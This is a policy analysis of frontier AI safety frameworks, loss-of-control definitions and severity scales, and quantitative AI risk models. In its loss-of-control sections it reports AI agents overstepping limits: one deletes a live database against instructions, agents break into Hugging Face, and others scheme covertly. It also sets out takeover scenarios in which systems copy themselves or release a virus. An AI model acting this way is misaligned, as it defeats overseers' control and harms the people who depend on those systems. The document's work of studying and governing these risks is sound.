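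| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: *meaningful* help that enables a novice to create a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a *highly dangerous*, *novel* threat, or completes the process alone | Tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic | CB-1: *significantly* helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons | CB-2: *significantly* helps more capable groups to make *novel* weapons | 2023, under the policy in force in June 2025 |
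| Google DeepMind | A single level, linked to a *heightened* risk of *severe* harm | None in most categories | Can relax security if similar models are widely available |

Suppose 100 novices try to complete a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for making a known pathogen. Two succeed with the tools of 2021, and six succeed with the new model. The model has tripled the success rate, but 94 of the 100 still fail. More trials would give better estimates of the two rates but would not settle whether the difference is large enough. A company could write a number into its threshold, as OpenAI has done for AI self-improvement. One way for a model to reach the Critical level in that category is to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months.

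"Novel" is vague in a different way. Most people would say that a pathogen described in a textbook is known and that one designed from scratch is novel. A known pathogen with one altered trait is a borderline case, and assessors who disagreed about whether it was novel would be disagreeing about which of Anthropic's two thresholds applies.

OpenAI's wording also leaves a gap. A model might enable a trained virologist to make a known pathogen in a month instead of a year. The virologist is not a novice and the pathogen is not new, so the model crosses neither threshold unless it can do the whole job alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places models that lower barriers for experts in the lowest of three tiers. The company may reasonably worry more about novices, since there are far more of them and experts can often manage without a model. But people with the right training are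 the most likely to succeed.

### What to compare a model with

Each term for "help" in the table implies a comparison with a baseline, and the companies do not agree on which baseline to use. The Forum contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the tools of a particular year, with a moving one, under which a new model's help is only what it adds to whatever is already available.

A moving baseline reflects current conditions, and a company that uses one need not hold back a model that makes no practical difference. But it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose five models are released in succession, and each makes a certain attack 15% more likely to succeed than the model before. Each increase looks small, but by the fifth model the attack is twice as likely to succeed as it was before the first. With a baseline fixed before the first model, assessors would see the whole increase.

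With a fixed baseline, however, a careful company may lose customers to a careless one, and the public may be no safer. OpenAI therefore compares capabilities with the tools of 2021 but may adjust the required safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must then say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy in June 2025 had a similar provision. These conditions prevent a company from quietly matching a careless rival, but they still let one developer's behaviour lower another's standards.

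### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed attempt to measure how much companies promise in these documents. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (which includes safeguards) and risk governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, and within each group the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment.

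Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve considerably by copying one another's commitments.

Scores for risk modelling, which means working out how a capability could lead to harm, were also low. Meta scored 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Meta published specific threat scenarios, and xAI set out five steps by which someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. No company published the probability or severity of the risks it had identified. A good account of a threat did not guarantee good protection against it, since xAI scored only 5% for risk treatment, the lowest of the 12.

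The companies did worst at looking for dangers they had not already named, and none scored above 10% for committing to a process to identify new kinds of risk. This weakens the argument that developers can respond to evidence sooner than legislators. Developers can do so for cyberattacks because they already test for them, but they may be no quicker to notice a danger nobody has listed.

The scores measure what the companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could score some passages differently. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Another ranking, by AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while this one gave them 20% and 21%. AI Lab Watch's ranking had a broader scope, so the two do not directly contradict each other, but the difference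 shows how much a score depends on what the assessor counts. Anthropic's results are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced with a third version in February 2026.

That older policy did deal well with the risk that a company tests too rarely and misses when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic committed to testing at fixed intervals of both time and computing power, and was the only company to score 100% on this point. However, frequent tests can still measure the wrong thing, and the evaluation cites earlier research that raised this concern.

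The researchers conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their own practices than for letting outsiders hold them to account. Supporters of developer-written categories could accept much of this. Engineers can use a rough threshold that their team expects to revise, but a term like "meaningful" gives a regulator little basis for deciding whether the company broke a commitment.

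### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework and came back

OpenAI's first framework included persuasion as a category. The Critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. It also listed "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers that nobody had identified yet. Two months later the company published the second version of the framework, which had no category for either.

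In the new text, OpenAI said persuasion did not belong in the framework because its risks did not fit the criteria, which require a specific kind of severe harm. It argued that many of the problems need solutions across a whole system or society, such as labels that show where content came from. It said it would continue to prohibit the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate influence operations.

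The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to deal with many of the effects of persuasive AI, but thought OpenAI should still track the most extreme ones. If a model could talk almost anyone into almost anything, he argued, labels on its output would not help much. Even the old High level described a model with roughly the skill to change the course of a country. He argued that a preparedness framework should track such risks long before they become problems.

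OpenAI has the better argument about ordinary influence campaigns. A test before release can show that a model writes convincing messages, but not who will send them, how many people will see them or whether anyone will change their vote. The company can probably learn more by monitoring how people use the model. The argument is much less convincing at the Critical level, where the danger would come from the model's own ability and monitoring might detect it too late.

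OpenAI's definition of severe harm also counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A model that swung a national election might cause none of these that an assessor could count, even if the result could not be reversed. Persuasion therefore fails the test largely because of what OpenAI chose to count. New evidence that models had become more persuasive would not restore it as a category unless that evidence pointed to deaths or financial losses on that scale.

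OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to comply with the EU's Code of Practice. The company now has to assess the risk, but it calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers, and so no threshold that a model could cross. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Google DeepMind had included harmful manipulation in its own framework by the time SaferAI assessed it, which suggests that such frameworks can cover the subject.

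### When a company sets its own threshold

OpenAI explained its changes in a public log, so critics could dispute its reasons. Outsiders have less to evaluate when a company deletes a threshold without explanation. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. A company that wanted to avoid its own rules could do the same, though this does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because its model had passed them.

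Astra is a better example for the companies. OpenAI kept its threshold and announced that a valuable new model had crossed it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. The Michael Dukakis Institute credited OpenAI with disclosing "unusually well, including facts against its own interest". The institute also noted that OpenAI had set the threshold, designed the scale and carried out the assessment, and that nobody outside the company could say whether "Critical" corresponded to any other developer's level.

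The case also shows that a company free to revise its framework at any time may still do so late. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. The company defined that level but did not specify safeguards for it, and said that development should halt until it had. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework eleven days after its first warning about Astra. Axios noted that most of the framework dated to 2023. OpenAI had apparently not published a finished replacement by the end of November.

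By then OpenAI itself was arguing for shared standards. In a post co-written by its chief executive, Sam Altman, it proposed common capability thresholds that developers could cross only after showing they had adequate safeguards, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The company argued that safety standards should not be left to individual companies without comparable benchmarks, partly because cautious developers would otherwise fall behind competitors. One measure it suggested was perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). If companies calculated perplexity on the same text in the same way, outsiders could compare the figures far more easily than they can compare terms such as "meaningful" and "significantly". But perplexity measures general ability, and two models with the same figure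 could differ a great deal in how much they would help someone attack a water utility or make a pathogen.

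## The case for graded scales: how to define loss of control

State laws and company frameworks rely on thresholds that a model or an event either crosses or does not. People who favour graded scales think such thresholds are a poor fit for threats that differ by degree, and their best example is loss of control.

Suppose a city lets an AI system run its water pumps. The system ignores an instruction and raises the pressure, and an operator switches it off within a minute. In a worse case, it locks the staff out, and the city has no safe water for a week while engineers replace the computers. In the worst case, AI systems come to run every utility in the country and resist all attempts to remove them, and nobody ever regains control. People lose control of an AI system in all three cases, but each case calls for different laws and a different response.

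If a yes-or-no definition of loss of control includes minor failures, most of the cases it covers will be trivial. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a search of more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot conversations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The search found 698 credible incidents over six months related to scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the user did not set). A regulator that had to treat each one as an emergency would soon stop paying attention. A definition limited to permanent loss of control avoids this problem, but it applies only once it is too late to act.

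With a graded scale, a legislator could require a log entry for the first case and an emergency response for the second, and fund work to prevent the third. The small failures would stay on record, and researchers could check them for signs of larger ones. Bollinger and colleagues adopt a graded view for similar reasons. They note that early writing on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a single event that either happens with a capable enough system or does not. That helped establish the problem as a research priority, but it largely left out losses that are partial or slow.

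### What the definitions disagree about

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an AI system that departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "potentially catastrophic consequences".

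The EU's Code of Practice refers to risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Apollo Research, which studies deception and related behaviour in AI models, gives the shortest definition in *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026): "humans no longer have control over an AI system and its impacts".

The table adds the definitions from two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, which differ from each other.

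| | How severe? | Must control be lost for good? | What has to go wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Not stated | The operator can't undo the outcome | The system exceeds its authorised limits |
| Somani and colleagues | Potentially catastrophic | Not stated | Human oversight fails |
| EU Code of Practice | Not stated in the definition itself | No | People can't reliably direct, change or stop the model |
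| Apollo Research | Not stated | Not stated | People no longer control the system and its effects |
| International report, 2025 | Not stated | No clear path to regaining control | Systems operate outside anyone's control |
| International report, 2026 | Not stated | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Systems operate outside anyone's control |

None of the six gives a length of time, and none requires the system to intend anything.

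Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on the definition used. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which an AI coding system deleted a live database after its user had told it not to change anything. The user could not "reliably direct" the system, so this was loss of control on a literal reading of the EU's definition. It would not count under RAND's definition, because deleting one database is not a catastrophe. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, the answer could depend on whether someone had kept a backup. Neither edition of the international report would count it, because people could easily regain control.

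The definitions divide differently over slow losses of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, in which the AI system undermines human control, intentionally or not, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Suppose the staff of the water utility approve whatever the AI system proposes, and after ten years none of them could run the plant without it. The system has never exceeded its authorised limits, so the institute's own definition seems to exclude this case. If the system is general-purpose and the consequences could be catastrophic, RAND's wording fits better because oversight has failed.

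The broadest definition of loss of control is in a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It lists several kinds of behaviour, any one of which qualifies, including operating "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". A customer-service chatbot that wrote a poem might meet that description. The list ends with behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity", and it is unclear whether those words limit the whole list or only its last item. If they limit the whole list, the definition excludes the poem and almost everything AI systems have done so far.

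### A scale in three bands

Stix and colleagues first looked for a definition of loss of control that everyone could share. They found none in writing about AI, and other industries didn't provide one either. In car safety, for example, loss of control can mean a skid, while in cybersecurity it can mean that someone has seen personal data without permission. They therefore turned to the scenarios people have in mind when they use the term.

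They reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and governments, and kept the passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. They then kept the scenarios that met at least one of four definitions, including the EU's and the senators', which left 40. Of these, 12 were specific enough for someone to estimate the economic cost.

They placed the 12 on a chart with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to stop whatever harm it has already set off. If the system has released a virus, for instance, people have to deal with both the system and the epidemic. Persistence does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

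The authors used economic cost to measure both. They argue that worse events cost more and that events which take longer to stop also cost more, and they cite research on blackouts, pandemics and recessions. Each axis runs from 0, for a cost of $1, to 100, for a cost of $550 trillion. The scale is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Each tenfold increase in cost therefore adds about seven points. The authors divided the chart into three bands:

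- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events of the greatest severity that are also permanent, such as human extinction.

Eight of the scenarios fell into the Bounded band, four into the Strict band and none into Deviation. The authors conclude that researchers generally use "loss of control" for events above a certain size, and that the term should not cover Deviations. They wrote this in November 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

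The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The 12 scenarios come from only eight works, and half of the scenarios come from just two. People also write detailed scenarios about disasters more often than about small events such as a deleted database, so the lack of small events may only reflect what researchers find worth writing about.

The chart also has just one dimension in practice, because the paper uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same score on both axes. The paper considers the two close enough for these 12 cases and calls for research on cases where they differ. For example, an AI system might freeze a country's payments for an afternoon, costing $5 billion, and then stop when someone unplugs it. Another might copy itself so widely that nobody can ever remove it, but do only $1 million of damage a year. Scoring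 by cost alone makes the first Bounded and the second a Deviation, although only the second system is still out of control.

### Where the lowest line comes from

Stix and colleagues took the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control from the US Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to identify the incidents that most threaten the country. The assessment set a level of economic loss above which each kind of incident counts as a national-level event. This threshold was $100 million for floods, hurricanes, cyberattacks on physical infrastructure and some other incidents, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues used the $1 billion figure, the highest of the economic thresholds, and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which scores 62 on their scale.

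Using an existing government figure is better than inventing one, because officials have already accepted it for other disasters. But the choice between the two figures affects how events are classified. Suppose an AI system wrecks several water plants and causes $500 million of damage. If human hackers had done the same, it would be a national-level event under the US assessment, but on the new scale it is only a Deviation. Losing control of a water plant seems more like an attack on physical infrastructure than an attack on data, so the lower figure would have been at least as natural a choice.

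Two of the scenarios show how wide the Bounded band is. In one, an AI system that helps people write emails gradually makes them more anxious and distrustful, and it takes years for everyone to notice. The cost estimate assumes that an extra 1% of American adults, or 2.74 million people, develop an anxiety disorder. At $2,305 each in medical costs, the total is $6.32 billion a year, which gives a score of 66. At an extra 0.2%, the cost would have been about $1.3 billion a year and the scenario would have been a Deviation. Nothing in the scenario suggests that the developers couldn't switch the system off.

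In the other scenario, an AI system secretly prepares and releases a highly contagious and lethal virus. The authors assumed that it would kill 25% to 35% of the world's population and valued each life at $50,000, following the legal scholar Richard Posner. The midpoint of their estimates is $120 trillion, which gives a score of 96. This scenario is also Bounded, because humanity survives. The Bounded band therefore includes both an outbreak of anxiety and the deaths of more than two billion people, so it gives emergency planners very little guidance. The authors expect further research to divide the band.

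Valuing each life at $50,000 also gives odd results lower down the scale. 20,000 deaths with no other damage would cost $1 billion and count as a Deviation. The paper uses that value only for scenarios of mass death, and surely doesn't intend 20,000 deaths to be classed as an inconvenience. But the example shows why it is difficult to use money as the only measure. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting casualties separately from property damage.

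### Describing a risk by its properties

Some of what people fear from loss of control has no obvious monetary value. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites the view that losing control is a harm in itself, alongside death and financial loss. Stix and colleagues left out scenarios in which people gradually lose influence over society because they were too uncertain for their method. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* handles such cases by describing each risk along seven dimensions and then setting out a pathway by which it could lead to harm.

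The paper distinguishes between sudden and gradual loss of control. In the sudden form, an AI system rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people and takes over. In the gradual form, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some critical event causes a catastrophe.

| Dimension | What it describes | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the harm is deliberate | Variable | Unintentional |
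| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted | Competent | Variable in the text, competent in the summary table |
| Entity | Whether people, AI or both cause the harm | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several interacting agents cause it | Single agent | Several agents |
| Linearity | Whether the causes form a simple chain or include feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
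| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spreads to others | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect | First-order | Variable in the text, first-order in the summary table |

In the paper's example of gradual loss of control, companies adopt AI systems because they are good at many kinds of work, and the systems displace people from paid jobs. People without work can no longer afford what they need, and they lose their autonomy. This risk is unintentional. It involves several agents because it results from many systems and employers rather than one rogue machine, and it is non-linear because the effects build on one another as society comes to depend on AI.

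Describing loss of control by its properties is more useful than giving it a single label, because the properties can help people decide what to do. The paper's main safeguard against sudden loss of control is to halt development before a system becomes too capable, for example as it approaches dangerous levels of automated research. Halting development would be a poor response to gradual loss of control, because people largely want the capable systems that start the process. Most of the work has to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still meet their needs. For non-linear risks in general, the paper recommends methods for studying how the parts of a whole system interact.

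However, the dimensions do not measure how severe or likely a risk is, so they cannot determine when a duty should begin. Applying them also takes a good deal of judgement, as the paper acknowledges. Its text and summary table differ on two of the seven properties of gradual loss of control. It also labels the reach of sudden loss of control "internalised", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those involved, even though its example of such a loss ends in human extinction. A legislator could still use the dimensions to choose the type of safeguard, and use a severity scale to decide how much of it to require.

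### Borders, hindsight and triggers

The obvious objection to bands is that they need boundaries too. A three-band scale has two boundaries to argue about, while a yes-or-no category has one. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries is exact, and they found no figure in the literature for where an existential catastrophe begins. Apollo Research's own summary of the work, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), calls the scale "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

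A vague border does less damage if the duties on either side are similar. If one band requires a report within a week and the next requires one within three days, putting an event in the wrong band is a small mistake. But this only works if the duties increase gradually. Putting an event on the wrong side of the $1.4 billion line is a much bigger mistake if events below it do not count as loss of control at all.

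Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes grading incidents by the response they justify. Class 0 incidents need only local measures, such as isolating one data centre. Class 1 incidents justify significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as cutting network connections or shutting down groups of data centres. Class 2 incidents justify widespread emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure, including power. He accepts that the boundaries between classes are unclear. The scheme is also somewhat circular, since officials must decide what response an incident justifies before they can classify it. It may therefore help them more in preparing the three kinds of response than in choosing between them.

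A harder problem is that people usually learn how severe an event was only after it is over. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, assigned a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. In the first hour, engineers could not have used any scale to determine the total damage. Similarly, an AI system that has just copied itself to a hundred outside computers may not have caused any harm yet. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an event can move from one band to another, and that it may be hard to say when people lost control.

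Measuring persistence separately from damage could help assessors. On the first night of an incident, staff can find out whether the shutdown command worked, whether the system has copied itself elsewhere and whether they still have their passwords, even though they cannot yet tell how much damage will follow. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels, from 0 to 5, also depend less on the final damage, because they mostly grade how widely worrying behaviour has appeared, from laboratory tests to many incidents in real use.

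Lawyers may object that a legal duty needs a single trigger, because a 72-hour reporting period has to start at a definite point. SB 53 provides a trigger for loss of control by requiring a death or bodily injury. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, and a graded scale does not provide them by itself.

Each legal duty can have its own trigger. Apollo Research argues that different legal obligations suit Deviation, Bounded and Strict loss of control, and that treating them alike leads people to overreact to minor failures and underprepare for serious crises. For the water utility, the law could require the developer to log any disobeyed instruction, to notify the regulator if a shutdown command fails, and to call in emergency services if the staff can't regain control within an hour. Each trigger would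 be a yes-or-no test, and together the three would form a scale.

OpenAI's High and Critical levels already work this way for capabilities, but the bands here classify events that are still unfolding. Neither Apollo Research nor Gruetzemacher reports a trial of duties attached to such bands. Bollinger and colleagues also use a graded view in their methods for detecting loss of control, but they say nobody has validated those methods against real incidents. Researchers could run a modest trial on past incidents, such as the deleted database, without waiting for a catastrophe. They could give safety teams and regulators only what people knew in the first hour of each incident and ask which band and duties applied. They could then reveal how each incident ended and see how many answers changed.

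## The case for numerical risk models, and for alternatives to a single probability

Thresholds and severity bands specify what a developer must do about a threat, but not how likely the threat is. Advocates of numerical estimates argue that developers already act on an estimate of that likelihood, even if they never write it down. Suppose a company would hold back a new model if it thought there was a one-in-ten chance of the model helping someone to kill 1,000 people within a year. If the company releases the model, it has judged the chance to be lower than that, even if it says the risk is too uncertain to quantify. Unless the company discloses its estimate, outsiders cannot dispute it.

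Numerical predictions are also easier to test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If damage stays flat, the analysts have good reason to think they made a mistake and can look for it. Almost any result could be said to fit a prediction of a "significant" rise. Regulators can also use numbers to set limits. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

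*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the companies' frameworks, compares AI today with nuclear power before 1975. The safety case for American reactors had long been that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through them. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very improbable, so they needed estimates of their probability. The first systematic study was heavily criticised when it came out in 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, developed from such minor events.

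This precedent is a better argument for writing assumptions down than for trusting the resulting probabilities, because it was the 1975 ranking of causes that held up. Nuclear engineers can also divide a plant into pumps, valves and generators and combine their failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can divide a modern AI system this way.

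### From a scenario to an estimate of damage

SaferAI published its six-step method in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

Analysts start by choosing which threat models to study. Combining the main types of attacker, target and route of attack gives 560 possible cyber scenarios. They drop the unrealistic ones and favour those that have been common in the past or that AI seems likely to change most. Murray and colleagues chose nine this way.

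The analysts then split each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. They also break down the probability of success by the steps of the attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and include only the steps the attack needs to succeed.

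The third step is to estimate every quantity for attackers who do not use AI, based on past incidents and other statistics. A specialist then reviews the figures. To test the review, the team sent one specialist 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that he could spot a bad figure, but it comes from only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

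Next, the analysts choose something measurable that indicates how capable an AI model is. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, but these two do not measure how many criminals would take up hacking or how much ransom they would collect.

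No data link benchmark scores to a criminal's chances of success, so the fifth step is expert elicitation. The analysts might show experts the hardest task an AI model can solve and ask how likely a crime group with full access to that model is to break into a particular company's network. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss and revise their answers.

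Finally, a computer draws a value for each quantity from one specialist's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times across all the specialists. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible results instead of a single figure. Comparing the results with and without AI gives the uplift.

### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. They worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The attackers ranked in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. Each specialist had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 sets of estimates, and then revise them after the discussion. SaferAI estimates that this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

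To cover all nine scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security specialists. In seven of the nine, attackers with the best AI of late 2025 caused more expected damage than attackers without AI. That AI could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. Expected damage rose significantly again for attackers with a hypothetical AI that could solve all of them.

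The results also suggest where defenders should concentrate. In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining higher access rights than moving between computers inside the network, while attackers with the AI of late 2025 had more trouble moving between computers.

The totals are much less reliable, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They checked whether specialists gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as a careful person might. A correlation of 1 would mean that a specialist did this consistently, but the nine specialists' correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One specialist seems to have overlooked the figure for attackers without AI, and gave AI-assisted attackers a value one-third as large.

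For the ransomware scenario, the team could compare the AI's estimates with those of human specialists. The probabilities differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the AI's estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the specialists' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI's. If the AI's estimates were also too low in the other scenarios, the published totals are too low.

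The results from the human estimates were also very lopsided. A few extremely costly outcomes pulled the average above the range that contained the middle half of the results. An official who quoted the average and one who quoted the median would describe quite different risks, even if both used the same simulation correctly.

### Why a ratio can be firmer than a total

An example with invented figures shows what such models can establish even when the totals are unreliable. Each year, groups like the four beginners make 20 attempts to cut off a city's water. The four steps are the same as before: the office network, the connection to the pump computers, the login and the harmful commands. Each step succeeds half the time, independently of the others. The expected number of successes is:

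20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 a year

An AI model then raises the chance of finding the connection, and of getting past the login, to 0.8:

20 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.2 a year

AI has multiplied the expected number of successes by 2.56. But nobody really knows how often the commands would stop the supply, because that depends on factors such as whether the staff can run the plant by hand. AI makes no difference to this step, and the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

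| Chance that the commands stop the supply | Successes a year without AI | Successes a year with AI | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 5.76 | 2.56 |

The total with AI could be less than one success a year or nearly six, but the factor by which AI raises the total stays the same because the unknown step appears in both calculations and cancels out. An analyst who knows little about water plants can therefore still estimate the relative increase in danger from the AI model.

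The ratio is not enough for some decisions, such as whether a risk is "material" under SB 53. For that, a developer also needs some idea of the total risk, since 2.56 times a negligible risk may still be negligible. The factor of 2.56 also applies only to the expected number of successes. The chance of at least one success in a year rises from about 72% to 97%, a factor of only 1.3.

The ratio can also be wrong if the steps depend on one another. For example, finding the connection and getting past the login may both depend on whether the utility has neglected its security, so that an attacker who manages one always manages the other. There would then be 2.5 successes a year without AI and 4 with it, and the factor would fall to 1.6. SaferAI's method partly deals with this by asking specialists how likely each step is once the attacker has completed the previous one, but it leaves out links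 between the main quantities. If attacks become more profitable, for example, more people will probably attempt them.

Leaving an attack route out of the model can make the estimated ratio too high or too low. For example, attackers might lock staff out of their office computers, leading managers to shut down the plant themselves. If this becomes possible only with AI and works once a year, the true ratio is 3.36. If it already worked once a year and AI doesn't change that, the true ratio is 1.87.

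The most uncertain quantities are often ones that AI changes. The specialists in the ransomware study disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage than about the probabilities. AI could increase both the number of attackers and the damage, so the uncertainty about them does not cancel out in estimates of how much AI increases the risk. That is why the human and AI estimates of that increase could differ tenfold.

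### Separating ignorance from chance

Other researchers want numbers but doubt that a single probability is the right one to ask for. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

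Lohn imagines a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence justifies only 1/6 confidence that a star will come up, a figure Lohn calls Belief. Two sides have no star, which leaves four that could have one, so the figure he calls Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance, and it closes once you have seen every side.

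Lohn suggests writing such a judgement as a "confidence triplet" of numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is 1 minus the second. To get a probability, he leaves out the ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two.

His approach is useful for the uncertain step in the water example. Suppose the attackers choose at random among ten utilities. Engineers have inspected two and found that harmful commands would stop the supply at one but not the other. They know nothing about the remaining eight. The triplet is [0.1, 0.1, 0.8], so Belief is 0.1, Plausibility is 0.9 and the probability is 0.5. If the engineers had inspected all ten and found five vulnerable, the probability would also be 0.5, but the triplet would be [0.5,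 0.5, 0].

An official who saw only the 0.5 could not tell these situations apart, although they call for different responses. In the first case, AI-assisted attackers could expect from 0.64 to 5.76 successes a year, and the obvious next step is to inspect more utilities. If the engineers inspected five more and found two vulnerable, the triplet would become [0.3, 0.4, 0.3], narrowing the range to 1.92 to 3.84. In the second, more inspections would add no information, and the money would be better spent on protecting the five vulnerable utilities.

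### Combining experts who disagree

Lohn also explains how to combine the judgements of several experts. In his example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, certainty that there will be no catastrophe, or a mixture. An analyst who considers the experts only 30% reliable can multiply their certainties by 0.3 and count the rest as ignorance.

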